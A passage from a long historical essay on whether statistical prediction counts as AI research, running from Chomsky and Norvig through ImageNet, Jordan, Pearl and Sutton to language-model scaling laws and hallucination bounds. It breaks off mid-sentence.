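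Norvig also answered an argument that Chomsky made in 1957. Chomsky had observed that neither "colorless green ideas sleep furiously" nor the same words in reverse had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would have to treat them as equally unlikely, though only the first is grammatical. This is true of a model that only counts word sequences. In 2000 Fernando Pereira used newspaper text to train a model that sorted words into hidden classes, and it made the grammatical sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one. This refutes the claim that statistical models cannot distinguish the two, but it does not show that people produce sentences in the same way. Norvig agreed with Chomsky that models that predict each word only from the few before it cannot be a complete account of language.

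Chomsky and Norvig wanted different things from a theory. Jones (2018), in *How We Became Instrumentalists (Again)*, a history of data analysis since the Second World War, quotes Vladimir Vapnik on a similar division between realists, who look for the law that generated the data, and instrumentalists, who look only for a function that predicts well. If the goal of AI is engineering, Norvig's evidence counts directly, since recognising speech takes intelligence in people. An AI researcher who hopes to learn how intelligence works has more reason to share Chomsky's complaint, as McCarthy did when he objected to chess programs that won by sheer computation.

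Nello Cristianini (2014), a machine learning researcher at Bristol, explains how Norvig's standard came to prevail within AI. He uses Thomas Kuhn's idea of a paradigm, the set of assumptions and values that a scientific community shares, and examines the contents of AI's longest-running conference series. In his account, newcomers learn a field's values mostly from the success stories its members repeat, which show them which questions are worth asking and what a good answer looks like. When data-driven systems replaced the older examples, AI's goals and expectations changed along with its methods. Norvig's reply fits this account well, since much of it is a list of such successes. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) adds that accurate prediction became the test of whether a machine had learned anything that counts as knowledge.

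If Cristianini is right, Langley and the researchers he criticised were judging the same work by different examples, and more experiments on shared data sets could not have settled their disagreement. Some of the new values came from outside AI. Jones traces them to engineers and applied statisticians, many with military funding, who had worked on pattern recognition since the 1950s and kept their distance from both symbolic AI and academic statistics. On this account, the change looks more like that group returning than AI researchers changing their minds.

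AIhub's *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (2020) summarises Cristianini's later argument that AI could not have achieved much of its recent success without shortcuts, such as training a system on a convenient proxy for what its designers want. A shortcut that is harmless in one setting can do damage in another, and Cristianini thought that researchers had to repair the assumptions they had built in.

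## 2012 to 2019: deep learning takes the name of AI, and two objections

Twenty years after Langley complained that ML had lost contact with AI, companies and newspapers usually called ML "AI", especially deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers. The research had not moved much closer to Langley's complete agent, but the programs worked far better. The best-known evidence of this improvement came from a contest in labelling photographs.

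### The ImageNet contest

Entrants to the ImageNet contest trained their programs on about 1.2 million photographs, each labelled with one of 1,000 categories, and the organisers tested the programs on new photographs. A program could make five guesses per photograph, and its "top-5 error" was the share of photographs for which all five were wrong. In 2012 a team from the University of Toronto won with an error of 15.3%, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up.

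*ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton 2017, a reprint of their 2012 paper) describes a network with 60 million adjustable weights, about 50 for every training image. Its early layers slide small filters across the whole picture, so the network can recognize a pattern learned in one part of the picture in other parts too. To limit overfitting, the team trained on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs, switched off half the units in some layers at random during training, and used weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Weight decay also lowered the error on the training images, which such a penalty would not be expected to do, so its effect went beyond trading fit for stability.

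The winning score came from averaging seven networks, two of which had trained on extra ImageNet pictures. A single network had an error of 18.2%, still eight percentage points lower than the runner-up's.

A statistician would have recognised the top layer as logistic regression, the method Efron used on the sick newborns, extended from two outcomes to 1,000. Its inputs are 4,096 numbers that the lower layers compute from the picture. The runner-up also fitted classifiers to the training data, but used image features that people had designed. Both entries were therefore ML, and the main difference was whether a person or the training procedure chose the features.

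Speech and translation followed the same pattern. In 2011 Microsoft researchers replaced the acoustic model in a standard speech recogniser with a deep network, and the share of words it got wrong in recorded telephone conversations fell from 27.4% to 18.5%. They kept the rest of the design, which descended from Jelinek's. In 2016 Google replaced its translation system with a neural one, and its researchers estimated from human ratings of simple sentences that errors had fallen by about 60%. The systems these networks replaced were already statistical. Researchers had moved from rules to data decades earlier, but few people outside the field called the result AI.

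### Evidence that the name moved

In December 2016 *The New York Times Magazine* published an article about Google's new translation system titled "The Great A.I. Awakening". In 2017 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told the company's developer conference that Google was now an "AI-first" company (Android Authority, 2018). In May 2018 Google renamed its research blog and social media channels from "Google Research" to "Google AI".

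In *Introducing Google AI*, Howard (2018) explained the name "Google AI" by citing the company's growing emphasis on "implementing machine learning techniques in nearly everything we do". The name also covered all of Google's state-of-the-art research, whether or not it involved learning. Google has since partly reversed the change, and the announcement is now on a website called Google Research.

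Researchers' vocabulary also changed. Hao (2019), in *We analyzed 16,625 papers to figure out where AI is headed next*, counted words in the abstracts of every paper in the AI section of arXiv, a public archive of research papers, from 1993 to November 2018. Among the 100 most common words, "logic", "constraint" and "rule" declined most, while "data", "network" and "performance" grew most. The rise of "performance" is consistent with Langley's complaint about "bake-offs".

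Hao's counts are weaker evidence of relabelling than the Google announcement, because they cover only papers already filed under AI. AI researchers may have switched to machine learning, or machine learning researchers may have started filing their papers as AI, and either would change the vocabulary of those papers in the same way.

*Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) is a history of the rivalry between neural networks and symbolic AI. Cardon and his colleagues gathered 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and linked the 100 most cited authors to one another when the same papers cited them. These authors fell into two cohesive groups. Cardon and his colleagues conclude that researchers with large data sets and fast computers took over the symbolic AI project by reviving the adaptive machines of cybernetics, which is close to Jones's account of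 a returning group of engineers. But the search terms they used to count work on each side leave out support vector machines, random forests and regression, so much of statistical ML appears on neither side of their comparison.

Some ML researchers were slower than their employers to adopt the name "AI". The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems, one of the main ML meetings, grew from under 2,000 attendees in 2012 to about 13,000 in 2019. The organisers changed its abbreviation in 2018 but kept the full name, which does not include "artificial intelligence".

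Hao also suggested that the era of deep learning might soon end. Pedro Domingos, an ML researcher at the University of Washington, had told her that a different technique dominates each decade and that the 2020s should be no exception. But the leading systems of 2026 are still deep networks.

### Jordan's three goals

Michael Jordan of Berkeley objected to the new name in his essay *Artificial Intelligence—The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet*. He posted it online in 2018, and the first issue of the *Harvard Data Science Review* reprinted it in 2019 with eleven commentaries. Jordan wrote that most of what the public called AI was what researchers had called ML for decades, and that researchers in statistics or optimisation might be surprised to find themselves suddenly called AI researchers. If he was right, a person could come to pass the community test without changing their work.

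Jordan separated three goals that he thought the name confused:

- Human-imitative AI aims at a machine with something like human intelligence, as McCarthy did.
- Intelligence augmentation uses computation and data to help people think and create. Search engines and translation programs are examples.
- Intelligent infrastructure is a network of computers, data and physical things that makes a whole system, such as transport or medicine, work better.

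Jordan argued that success at imitating people was neither sufficient nor necessary for success at the other two. Building a car that drove as well as a person would not show how to coordinate a hundred thousand cars in a city, a problem he thought was closer to air traffic control. Humans are also not the obvious model for such a system, since they did not evolve to make decisions on that scale or to combine data from thousands of sources. He pointed out that chemical engineers did not start by building an artificial chemist to design factories.

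*Is AI Just Recycled Intelligence, Which Needs Economics to Help It Along?* (2019), a Conversable Economist blog post on the exchange, reproduces Jordan's main example, which came from his wife's pregnancy. An ultrasound showed white spots around the heart of the fetus, and a geneticist put the risk of Down syndrome at one in 20. The test that would settle it carried a risk of about one in 300 of killing the fetus. Jordan traced the one-in-20 figure to a British study from ten years earlier that had used a lower-resolution machine, and told the geneticist that the spots were probably noise. She replied that this explained why diagnoses had gone up when the new machine arrived. The couple declined the test and had a healthy daughter.

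In Jordan's account, nobody had made an error in the original statistics. The medical system had applied a prediction rule to pictures from a different kind of machine, and nobody had kept track of where the rule came from. Jordan wanted an engineering discipline that would routinely prevent such failures. The case is a good example of a problem that a better classifier trained on the old pictures would not fix. But it supports his argument against human-imitative AI less well than he thought. A person caught the error by noticing something odd and reading the original study, and a machine that could do that would be a success for human-imitative AI.

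Driverless taxis also complicate the argument about cars. They now carry paying passengers in several American cities without a citywide coordination system. They rely on detailed maps and remote staff, so they do not simply imitate a good driver, but work on the individual car got further than the comparison with air traffic control would suggest.

### Replies to Jordan, and his rejoinder

Barbara Grosz, who had worked in AI since the 1970s, mostly agreed with Jordan. In *Some Reflections on Michael Jordan's article "Artificial Intelligence"* (2019), she credited him with showing that many people had lost sight of the richness of human intelligence and had failed to separate foundational understanding from engineering. She supported his call for an engineering discipline whose systems "should be built to work as claimed", but thought he had left out an important lesson from AI's history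 and a crucial part of the engineering challenge. The distinction between understanding and engineering matters for classifying research as AI or statistics, since the ImageNet network was an engineering success that explained little about how people see.

The statistician David Donoho was harsher, and in *Comments on Michael Jordan's Essay "The AI Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet"* (2019) called what the new systems did "recycled intelligence". In his account, people record what they do when faced with a task, and a program reuses the records to make decisions that score as well as theirs, or slightly better because it never gets tired. Donoho denied that this augments human abilities, since it adds nothing people could not already do, and warned that it can be systematically wrong. His example was the spelling checker, which is as likely to introduce a memorable mistake into a careful speller's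 text as to improve it.

Recycling describes how many systems start, but it is a poor guide to what they can eventually do. The description fits the ImageNet network well, because people had supplied all 1.2 million labels. It fitted some other systems badly even then. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google's sister company DeepMind, learned the board game Go from the rules alone by playing against itself, then won 100 games out of 100 against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the best human players. Language models do start from recorded human behaviour, but they have since solved mathematical problems that no person had solved.

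In his rejoinder, *Dr. AI or: How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Economics*, Jordan asked readers to imagine Martians looking at Earth for a kind of intelligence worth copying. They might give up on the brain as too complicated and notice instead that almost every restaurant in a city has its ingredients every day, though nobody is in charge of the supply. Jordan wanted to add economics to "the blend of computer science and statistics that is currently being called 'AI'", without replacing computer science.

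Jordan gave the example of an app that recommends routes to the airport. To illustrate the problem with invented numbers, suppose the bridge takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 50 cars, and the ring road takes 30 minutes plus one for every 50. With 100 cars on each, the app correctly predicts 22 minutes by the bridge and 32 by the ring road. It then sends 1,000 new users over the bridge, and the added traffic makes its prediction wrong by raising the trip to 42 minutes. Jordan proposed a market in which drivers could pay more for the faster road. If a charge moved 300 of the new users to the ring road, the bridge would take 36 minutes and the ring road 38.

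Stephen Hanson, a cognitive scientist, wrote a rebuttal of Jordan's essay. AIhub's *What is AI?* (2021) introduces a recorded conversation in which Hanson and Jordan discussed AI as an engineering discipline.

Jordan has kept to his view as the systems have improved. In *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI* (2025), he places language models "fully in the ML tradition", since they adjust the parameters of a large predictor by following the slope of its error. The novelty was the data, human language in huge quantities, and he thinks the fluent output brought the phrase "AI" back. In an interview with Machine Learning Street Talk, *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026), he said he had never thought of himself as an AI researcher and called artificial general intelligence "a PR term". He also conceded that the old AI problem had been solved, in some ways, if one defines it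 as narrowly as the Turing test does.

He told the interviewer that language models had brought the buzzword back perhaps five years earlier, but that date is too late. He had published his own complaint about the buzzword in 2018, the year Google adopted the name, and by then work on photographs, speech and translation had already done much to revive it.

Jordan's technical case for statistics has become more specific. Biologists can now use some 200 million protein structures predicted by DeepMind's AlphaFold. Jordan and his colleagues found that if they treated the predictions as measurements when testing a particular hypothesis, they got a very narrow confidence interval far from the true value. Their method, prediction-powered inference, corrects the predictions with a small number of laboratory results. In the simplest case,

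$$\text{estimate} = \text{average prediction over all cases} + \text{average of (truth} - \text{prediction) over the measured cases}.$$

Suppose a model predicts that 30% of a million proteins have some property. Among 400 proteins that a laboratory has measured, the model predicts 28%, but the true figure is 34%. Adding the 6-point difference to the original 30% gives a corrected estimate of 36%, whose uncertainty comes mostly from how much the model's errors vary among the 400. Here an AI system makes the predictions and a statistician works out how far to trust them, but a machine doing science by itself would need to do both.

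### Pearl's objection: curve fitting

Jordan thought people were giving ML the wrong name. Judea Pearl, who had brought Bayesian networks into AI in the 1980s, thought it was missing an ability that any intelligent machine needs. In *The Book of Why* (2018), written with Dana Mackenzie, and in interviews that year, he argued that deep learning's impressive achievements amounted to "just curve fitting". He sorted questions about cause and effect into three levels:

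| Level | Typical question | Notation |
|---|---|---|
| Association | How likely is recovery among patients who took the pill? | P(y \| x) |
| Intervention | How likely is recovery if we give patients the pill? | P(y \| do(x)) |
| Counterfactual | This patient took the pill and recovered. Would she have recovered without it? | P(y of x′ \| x, y) |

The expression do(x) means that somebody sets x, whatever its value would otherwise have been. In the last row, "y of x′" is the outcome the patient would have had under the other treatment, x′. Pearl claims that, without further assumptions, data from one level are not enough to answer questions from a higher one.

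Two small models are enough to prove this for the step from association to intervention. A hospital has records of 1,000 patients. Of the 500 who took a pill, 400 recovered, and of the 500 who did not, 100 recovered.

In one possible world, patients toss a coin to decide whether to take the pill, and taking it raises their chance of recovery from 20% to 80%.

In another scenario, the pill does nothing. Half the patients have a mild form of the illness and always recover, and half have a severe form and never do. The hospital doesn't record which form a patient has. Mild patients feel well enough to go to the pharmacy, so 80% of them take the pill, compared with 20% of severe patients. The 500 people who took it are then 400 mild cases and 100 severe ones, and the 500 who didn't are 100 mild cases and 400 severe ones.

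| | The pill works | The pill does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery among those who took it | 80% | 80% |
| Recovery among those who did not | 20% | 20% |
| Recovery if everyone takes it | 80% | 50% |
| Recovery if nobody takes it | 20% | 50% |

The records look the same in both worlds and would go on looking the same with a billion patients. The difference lies in which average one takes. Write s for the severity of the illness. In the world where the pill does nothing,

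$$
\begin{aligned}
P(\text{recovery}\mid \text{pill}) &= \sum_s P(\text{recovery}\mid \text{pill},s)\,P(s\mid \text{pill}) = 1(0.8)+0(0.2)=0.8,\\
P(\text{recovery}\mid do(\text{pill})) &= \sum_s P(\text{recovery}\mid \text{pill},s)\,P(s) = 1(0.5)+0(0.5)=0.5.
\end{aligned}
$$

People who choose the pill are mostly mild cases, but if the hospital gives it to everyone, half of them are severe.

So no method can work out the effect of the pill from these records alone, whether it is a straight line or a network with 60 million weights, and however much computing time it gets. In that respect the result is stronger than Minsky and Papert's theorem about single units, which stops applying once someone adds a layer. The best predictor is the same in both worlds and is wrong for 20% of patients. A program that found it would fully meet the standard of Breiman's algorithmic culture.

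The result depends on the assumption that the learner has only these records, and there are several ways to avoid it. If the hospital starts recording severity, the learner can find the answer immediately, because all the mild patients recover with or without the pill. Statisticians routinely adjust for variables like severity, although this assumes that there is no other hidden cause.

A system that can experiment does not need that assumption. It can choose 100 patients at random and give them the pill. About 80 will recover if the pill works and about 50 if it does nothing, and a useless pill would see 80 recoveries by chance less than once in a million trials. Reinforcement learning programs can experiment, at least inside their games, because they choose a move and see what follows. Hao found that mentions of reinforcement learning in AI abstracts were rising fast when Pearl was writing.

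A system that only reads can also escape Pearl's objection. A sentence such as "in a randomised trial the pill had no effect" is an observation for the program that reads it, but it reports an intervention that somebody else carried out. Pearl's argument concerns tables of pills and recoveries, and it does not rule out a program learning about causes from medical journals. Such a program depends on the journals being right, and for a new pill that nobody has tested, it has only the hospital's records to use unless it can reason from what it has read about similar drugs. Pearl's objection to curve fitting therefore applies much better to the image classifiers of 2012 than to later language models.

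Experiments do not settle everything either. Suppose a perfect trial finds 80% recovery with the pill and 20% without. The pill might cure 60% of patients, while another 20% recover regardless and 20% never recover. Or it might cure 80% and harm the other 20%, who would have recovered without it. Both fit these results. If a patient took the pill and recovered, the chance that she would have recovered anyway is 20/80, or 25%, in the first case and zero in the second. A court deciding whether a drug company deserves the credit or the blame needs that number, which can't be calculated from the trial alone.

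Pearl's levels do not match the division between AI and statistics. Researchers can answer questions about intervention with the randomised experiment, which the statistician Ronald Fisher developed in the 1920s, but they can answer only questions about association with the ImageNet network, which the press called AI. Cox had made a similar point with his X-ray example in his reply to Breiman. Pearl added a proof, and the claim that a machine must be able to handle questions beyond association to count as intelligent. Judged by its aim, his work on causes is AI research, even where a statistician could have written all the mathematics.

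### Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson"

Pearl wanted researchers to give machines a model of cause and effect. Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, thought the history of AI was evidence against building most kinds of knowledge into machines. In *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay from March 2019, he argued that general methods that make use of more computation had proved the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

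Sutton described a recurring pattern in which researchers build their knowledge of a problem into a program, which helps at first and is satisfying to do. Then progress levels off, computing gets cheaper, and a simpler method that can use the extra computation overtakes theirs. In chess, deep search beat programs built around human understanding of the game. Twenty years later, search combined with learning from self-play did the same in Go. In vision, networks that learned their own features displaced the edges and shapes that people had designed, as in the 2012 contest. Sutton named search and learning as the two methods that seem able to use more computation without limit.

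Sutton wrote that statistical methods won ARPA's speech recognition competition in the 1970s, but the winner, Harpy, was less fully statistical than IBM's system. Harpy's success supports his claim about search better than his claim about learning.

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had also commented on Jordan's essay, replied within days in a post called *A Better Lesson*. He pointed out that people had built knowledge into the image networks too. Sliding a filter across the picture builds in the assumption that a cat is a cat wherever it appears, so the network does not have to learn this. Sutton had allowed for a few such assumptions. The no-free-lunch theorem implies that some are unavoidable, so the two men disagreed mainly about how many to build in and how specific they should be.

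Sutton was criticizing symbolic AI and its hand-written rules, but his argument also applies to much refined statistical modelling. A statistician who decides that an outcome depends on five variables in a particular curved way, with noise of a particular shape, is writing down knowledge about the problem much as the builder of an expert system does. If data and computing power keep growing, then by Sutton's argument a general method will eventually predict better than that model. Deep learning's results since 2019, including those from language models far larger than any he could have cited, have mostly supported his argument.

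The prediction depends on the data growing. Breiman had 155 hepatitis patients, and computation could not have given him more. When cases are this few, as they are in much of medicine and social science, a sound assumption about the subject may help more than a flexible method. Extra computation does not help in Pearl's hospital example either, unless the system uses it to plan an experiment or to draw on what other people have found.

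Sutton's argument also does not count against statistical theory in general. Weight decay, cross-validation and bounds on error are general in his sense, because they work for any network and any data set. If research is judged by its use in AI, Sutton's history gives more reason to value a theorem about how error falls as data grow than an elegant model of one hospital's records, although a statistics journal might publish both.

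In the 2026 interview, Jordan's questioner brought up Sutton and then asked about people in Silicon Valley who expect to get the economics "for free" once they train many agents together. Jordan answered that a chemical engineer of the 1940s could also have thrown things together to see what worked, but "you'd get a lot of explosions". His analogy is a reason to be careful about what people build and release, but it is not evidence against Sutton's claim, which was about which methods end up performing best.

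## 2020 to 2026: what language models show about research on prediction

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Developers first fit the model to an enormous collection of text, a stage called pretraining. They do this by maximum likelihood estimation, which statisticians have used for about a century. This method chooses the parameters that make the observed data most probable.

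The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so making the text as probable as possible means making the average of

$$-\ln P(\text{next token}\mid \text{all the tokens before it})$$

as small as possible. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, point out that any probability distribution over documents can take this form. Statistically, then, predicting one token at a time is no restriction.

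Suppose the text so far is "The patient made a full", and the model gives "recovery" a probability of 0.5 and "statement" 0.1. If the next word is "recovery", the loss is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. If it is "statement", the loss is 2.30. Each training step adjusts the scores from which the model computes its probabilities. When "recovery" is the next word, its score goes up in proportion to 1 − 0.5, and the score for "statement" goes down in proportion to 0.1. Logistic regression with many outcomes works the same way.

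If "recovery" follows those words 80% of the time, the average loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability of exactly 0.8. Maximum likelihood therefore pushes a model towards calibration, which means that events it gives an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time.

Jelinek's group at IBM was already fitting language models by maximum likelihood in the 1970s, since the word frequencies they counted are maximum likelihood estimates. Today's models differ in that they have billions of parameters, use many thousands of earlier tokens to predict the next one, and are trained on trillions of tokens.

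After pretraining, developers train the model with reinforcement learning. The model writes many answers to a problem, a program or a person scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more probable. Code that passes its tests gets a high score whether or not it resembles anything in the pretraining text.

By late 2026 systems trained in these two stages can discuss almost any subject, write and repair software, carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision, and prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove. In February the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cited a study in which AI systems succeeded about 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 30 minutes. By December they often finished tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, though they still make false statements with confidence.

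### An argument from language models

Language models suggest that research on statistical prediction is AI research. AI aims at broad competence, and developers have come closer to that aim by training language models on statistical prediction.

In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) deny that the field shares the aim of building "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). They argue that talk of AGI creates an illusion of consensus, because researchers disagree about what the phrase means and how much generality is desirable. OpenAI, for instance, defines AGI by performance at economically valuable work, but Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider it contentious to set research goals by economic value. They want the field to pursue many specific goals, and they propose "supporting and benefiting human beings" if a unifying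 goal proves useful.

This objection weakens the argument less than it seems to. If AI has many goals, including translation and programming, research that helps with those tasks still advances AI. Having more goals makes the test by aim easier to pass. But if the goal were simply to benefit people, Efron's regression on sick newborns would pass too, and the test would no longer separate AI from medicine.

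Blili-Hamelin and her colleagues make a stronger argument when they question whether language models have made progress. They argue that researchers chase top scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, and that these scores poorly predict performance in real use. This is a good reason to distrust a small rise in a score, but a weaker reason to doubt that a system has become more competent when it writes working software or proves an open conjecture.

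Language models are also no longer trained only to predict text. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science*, an article in the analyst newsletter SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built its flagship models o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one pretrained model, GPT-4o, so its gains over 18 months came only from later training. Reinforcement learning is the part of ML that O'Connor thought owed least to statistics. But it depends on pretraining, because a model that wrote random tokens would almost never produce a working program to reward.

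### Where the gains came from

The argument is weakest in its last step, because even if prediction made language models competent, research on prediction may not have. Maximum likelihood was already an old method, and the competence could have come from bigger computers and the engineers who kept them running. Eric Xing, an ML researcher, raised a version of this objection with his fellow panellists at a 2024 statisticians' meeting, which Donoho, Kang and colleagues (2026) transcribed in *"Rebuilding" Statistics in the Age of AI*.

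Researchers have tried to measure the contribution of better methods by the computation they save. If a new method reaches the same performance as an old one with half the computation, the gain is twofold. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that it took 8.4 months for better methods to cut the computation behind a given result in half, about a 2.7-fold gain each year. Their 95% confidence interval for that period ran from 4.5 to 14.3 months. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), their data covered 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

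Ho's group fitted a statistical model to systems that other people had built, and assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. Ho later conceded, in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, that this assumption was clearly false and that the true growth rate might be as much as nine times slower. Ho also suggested in the post that much of what researchers had called algorithmic progress came from better data.

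Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, instead ran experiments on a small modern language model, undoing one improvement at a time and measuring how much more computation the model needed. Most improvements reduced the computation needed by less than a factor of 2. Together, they reduced it by a factor of 7.9 compared with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads text one token after another. Multiplying the separate gains would have predicted a factor of 21.7. Including published estimates for changes they had not tested brought the total to about 76, while Ho's estimate implied 22,000 over the whole period.

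They found most of the missing gain when they varied the size of the models. The transformer, a network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017, needed about an eighth of the LSTM's computation to reach an easy target and a twenty-ninth to reach a harder one. Its advantage grew with scale. Extrapolated to the training budgets of 2023, the gains were:

| Change | Gain in efficiency | Share of total (log scale) |
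|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and amount of text | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes included | 2.6 | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Ho called this extrapolation heroic, since the LSTM experiments used less than a ten-thousandth of a 2023 computing budget. If it is roughly right, most of the gain came from one design, the transformer. Its inventors wanted a translation network that could process all the words of a sentence in parallel, and they did not derive the design from a theory of estimation. The better balance between model size and training text, however, came from fitting a curve to experimental results, which is ordinary statistical work.

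Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, later found a larger role for data. They trained small models on combinations of published model recipes and public text collections, using one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, the newest text gave a gain of 12.0 over the oldest, compared with 3.7 for the newest recipe. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and warned that careful text selection may matter less for large models, which have capacity to spare. One of the text selection methods was itself statistical, since it used a classifier trained to predict which documents would improve a model.

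At the frontier, computation grew far more than efficiency did. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) collected scores on a test of general knowledge and reasoning for 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They regressed the scores on computation, release period and developer. Methods that spread across the industry improved efficiency 7.5-fold, while the computation behind the top model grew about 5,000-fold. Computation accounted for 80–90% of the best models' performance. Methods mattered more below the frontier, where the computation that major developers needed to reach a modest fixed score fell fiftyfold.

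A regression like this credits computation with gains that also depended on the network's design. All the leading models in the sample were transformers, and if Gundlach and colleagues are right, LSTMs would have gained much less from the same 5,000-fold increase in computation. Patel and Han similarly think research on models was valuable mainly because it made larger amounts of computation usable at all. Mertens and colleagues also calculated computation from model size and amount of text, which leaves out the computation used for reinforcement learning.

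The argument from language models therefore depends on what "research on statistical prediction" includes. If it includes designing transformers and choosing training text, such research produced a large part of the gains, though few statistics departments did that work. If it means new estimators and bounds on error, these studies attribute little of the gains to it. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers an explanation: developers can train systems directly to improve a measured score, so performance can rise without a mature scientific theory. The success of language models is a good reason to count some research on prediction as AI research, but it doesn't justify counting all of it.

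### Re-estimating a scaling law

The balance between model size and text came from a regression that contained mistakes. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They described the resulting loss by a scaling law,

$$L(N,D)=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the loss that would remain however large both became, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Training takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so on a fixed budget a larger model has to make do with less text. The loss is lowest when

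$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}}=\frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}},$$

the point at which a 1% larger model and 1% more text would help equally. Hoffmann's group estimated the best balance in three ways and then trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and about 20 tokens for each. It outperformed larger models.

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the third method, which fits the whole equation at once. They did not have the original data, so they reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. Their estimates were noticeably different:

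| | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
| Re-estimated | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085.4 | 0.366 |

The DeepMind researchers confirmed that the main cause was averaging the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, which made the numbers so small that the fitting program stopped too early. They had also rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28 in the published text, which inflates the data term by about 13% for a typical training set. The early stopping also explained why some confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such narrow intervals would require about 600,000 training runs, and DeepMind probably had fewer than 500.

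The original equation implied that developers should use about 70 tokens per parameter. The corrected one implies about 20, which agrees with DeepMind's other two methods and with the ratio used to train Chinchilla. On Chinchilla's computing budget, 70 tokens per parameter would have meant training a model of 37 billion parameters on 2.6 trillion tokens. This would have wasted about 15% of the computation, according to the corrected equation. The correction confirmed DeepMind's choice for Chinchilla, but it mattered more to researchers who had used the published equation to explain why scaling laws exist or to calculate the combined cost of training and running a model.

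The rule of 20 training tokens per parameter has held up in further checks. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that DeepMind's reported model sizes differed by up to 15.2% from those given by a standard formula, but the ratio was about 20 with either set of sizes.

Czech, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2*, found a costlier fault in another DeepMind method, which many companies have adopted. For each budget, developers train models of several sizes, fit a parabola to their losses, and take the parabola's lowest point as the best size. But the true curve is lopsided unless α and β are equal, so this estimate is slightly off even when the data contain no noise. On data from Meta's Llama 3, the method recommended about 60% more text than fitting the whole equation did. At the scale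 of the largest Llama 3 model, that would waste 6.5% of the training budget, or about $1.4 million (90% confidence interval: $412,000 to $2.9 million). Nearly all the waste disappeared when the researchers discarded experiments with badly centred model sizes or very flat curves.

Two of the paper's five authors work in a statistics department. The paper's remedy is to search over the two exponents and, for each pair of values, fit E, A and B by least squares, requiring that none be negative. This version of least squares, the method of Gauss and Legendre, now helps researchers plan the training of language models.

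A larger uncertainty remains when developers use these curves to forecast. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, found that scaling laws are subject to what Breiman called the Rashomon effect, in which many models fit the data equally well. They took four published sets of training runs, looked for curves that fitted at least as well as the one the standard procedure returned, and extended them to 300 times the largest computation in the data. Equally good curves gave estimates of the computation needed to reach a given loss that differed by a factor of 14 to 146. Poor optimisation caused part of that range, but in simulated data two curves within 1% of the best possible fit still differed by a factor of about 75.

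These papers belong to both fields because they use the statistical methods of regression and experimental design to help train better AI systems. They directly reduce computation only slightly compared with its 5,000-fold growth, but a company about to spend a large sum on one training run has good reason to want to know that its forecast could be wrong by a factor of ten.

### A lower bound on false statements

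Language models sometimes invent facts, a fault that researchers call hallucination. Kalai and Vempala explained part of it with the Good–Turing estimator, which Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in 1953. It estimates the probability that the next observation will be something not yet seen in the sample.

Suppose item i turns up with probability pᵢ on each of n independent draws. The chance that the next draw is an item missing from the sample is, on average,

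$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^n.$$

An item appears exactly once in the sample with probability npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding these up and dividing by n gives the expected share of the sample made up of items that appear once:

$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i)^{n-1}.$$

For a large sample the two sums are almost the same. Removing each observation in turn, as in the check on the line through three points, also shows why. The rest of the sample lacks the removed item exactly when that item appeared only once. If 20 of 100 butterflies in a net are each the only one of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%.

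The reasoning about butterflies also applies to statements of people's birthdays. If 20% of the birthday statements in the training text are the only mention of that birthday, then about 20% of birthday statements in new text from the same source will concern birthdays that the training text never gave. A calibrated model has to assign about 20% of its probability to such statements. But the training text doesn't show which date is right, and for each person 364 of 365 dates are wrong, so about 19.95 of those 20 percentage points go to false statements.

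Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With probability of at least 99%,

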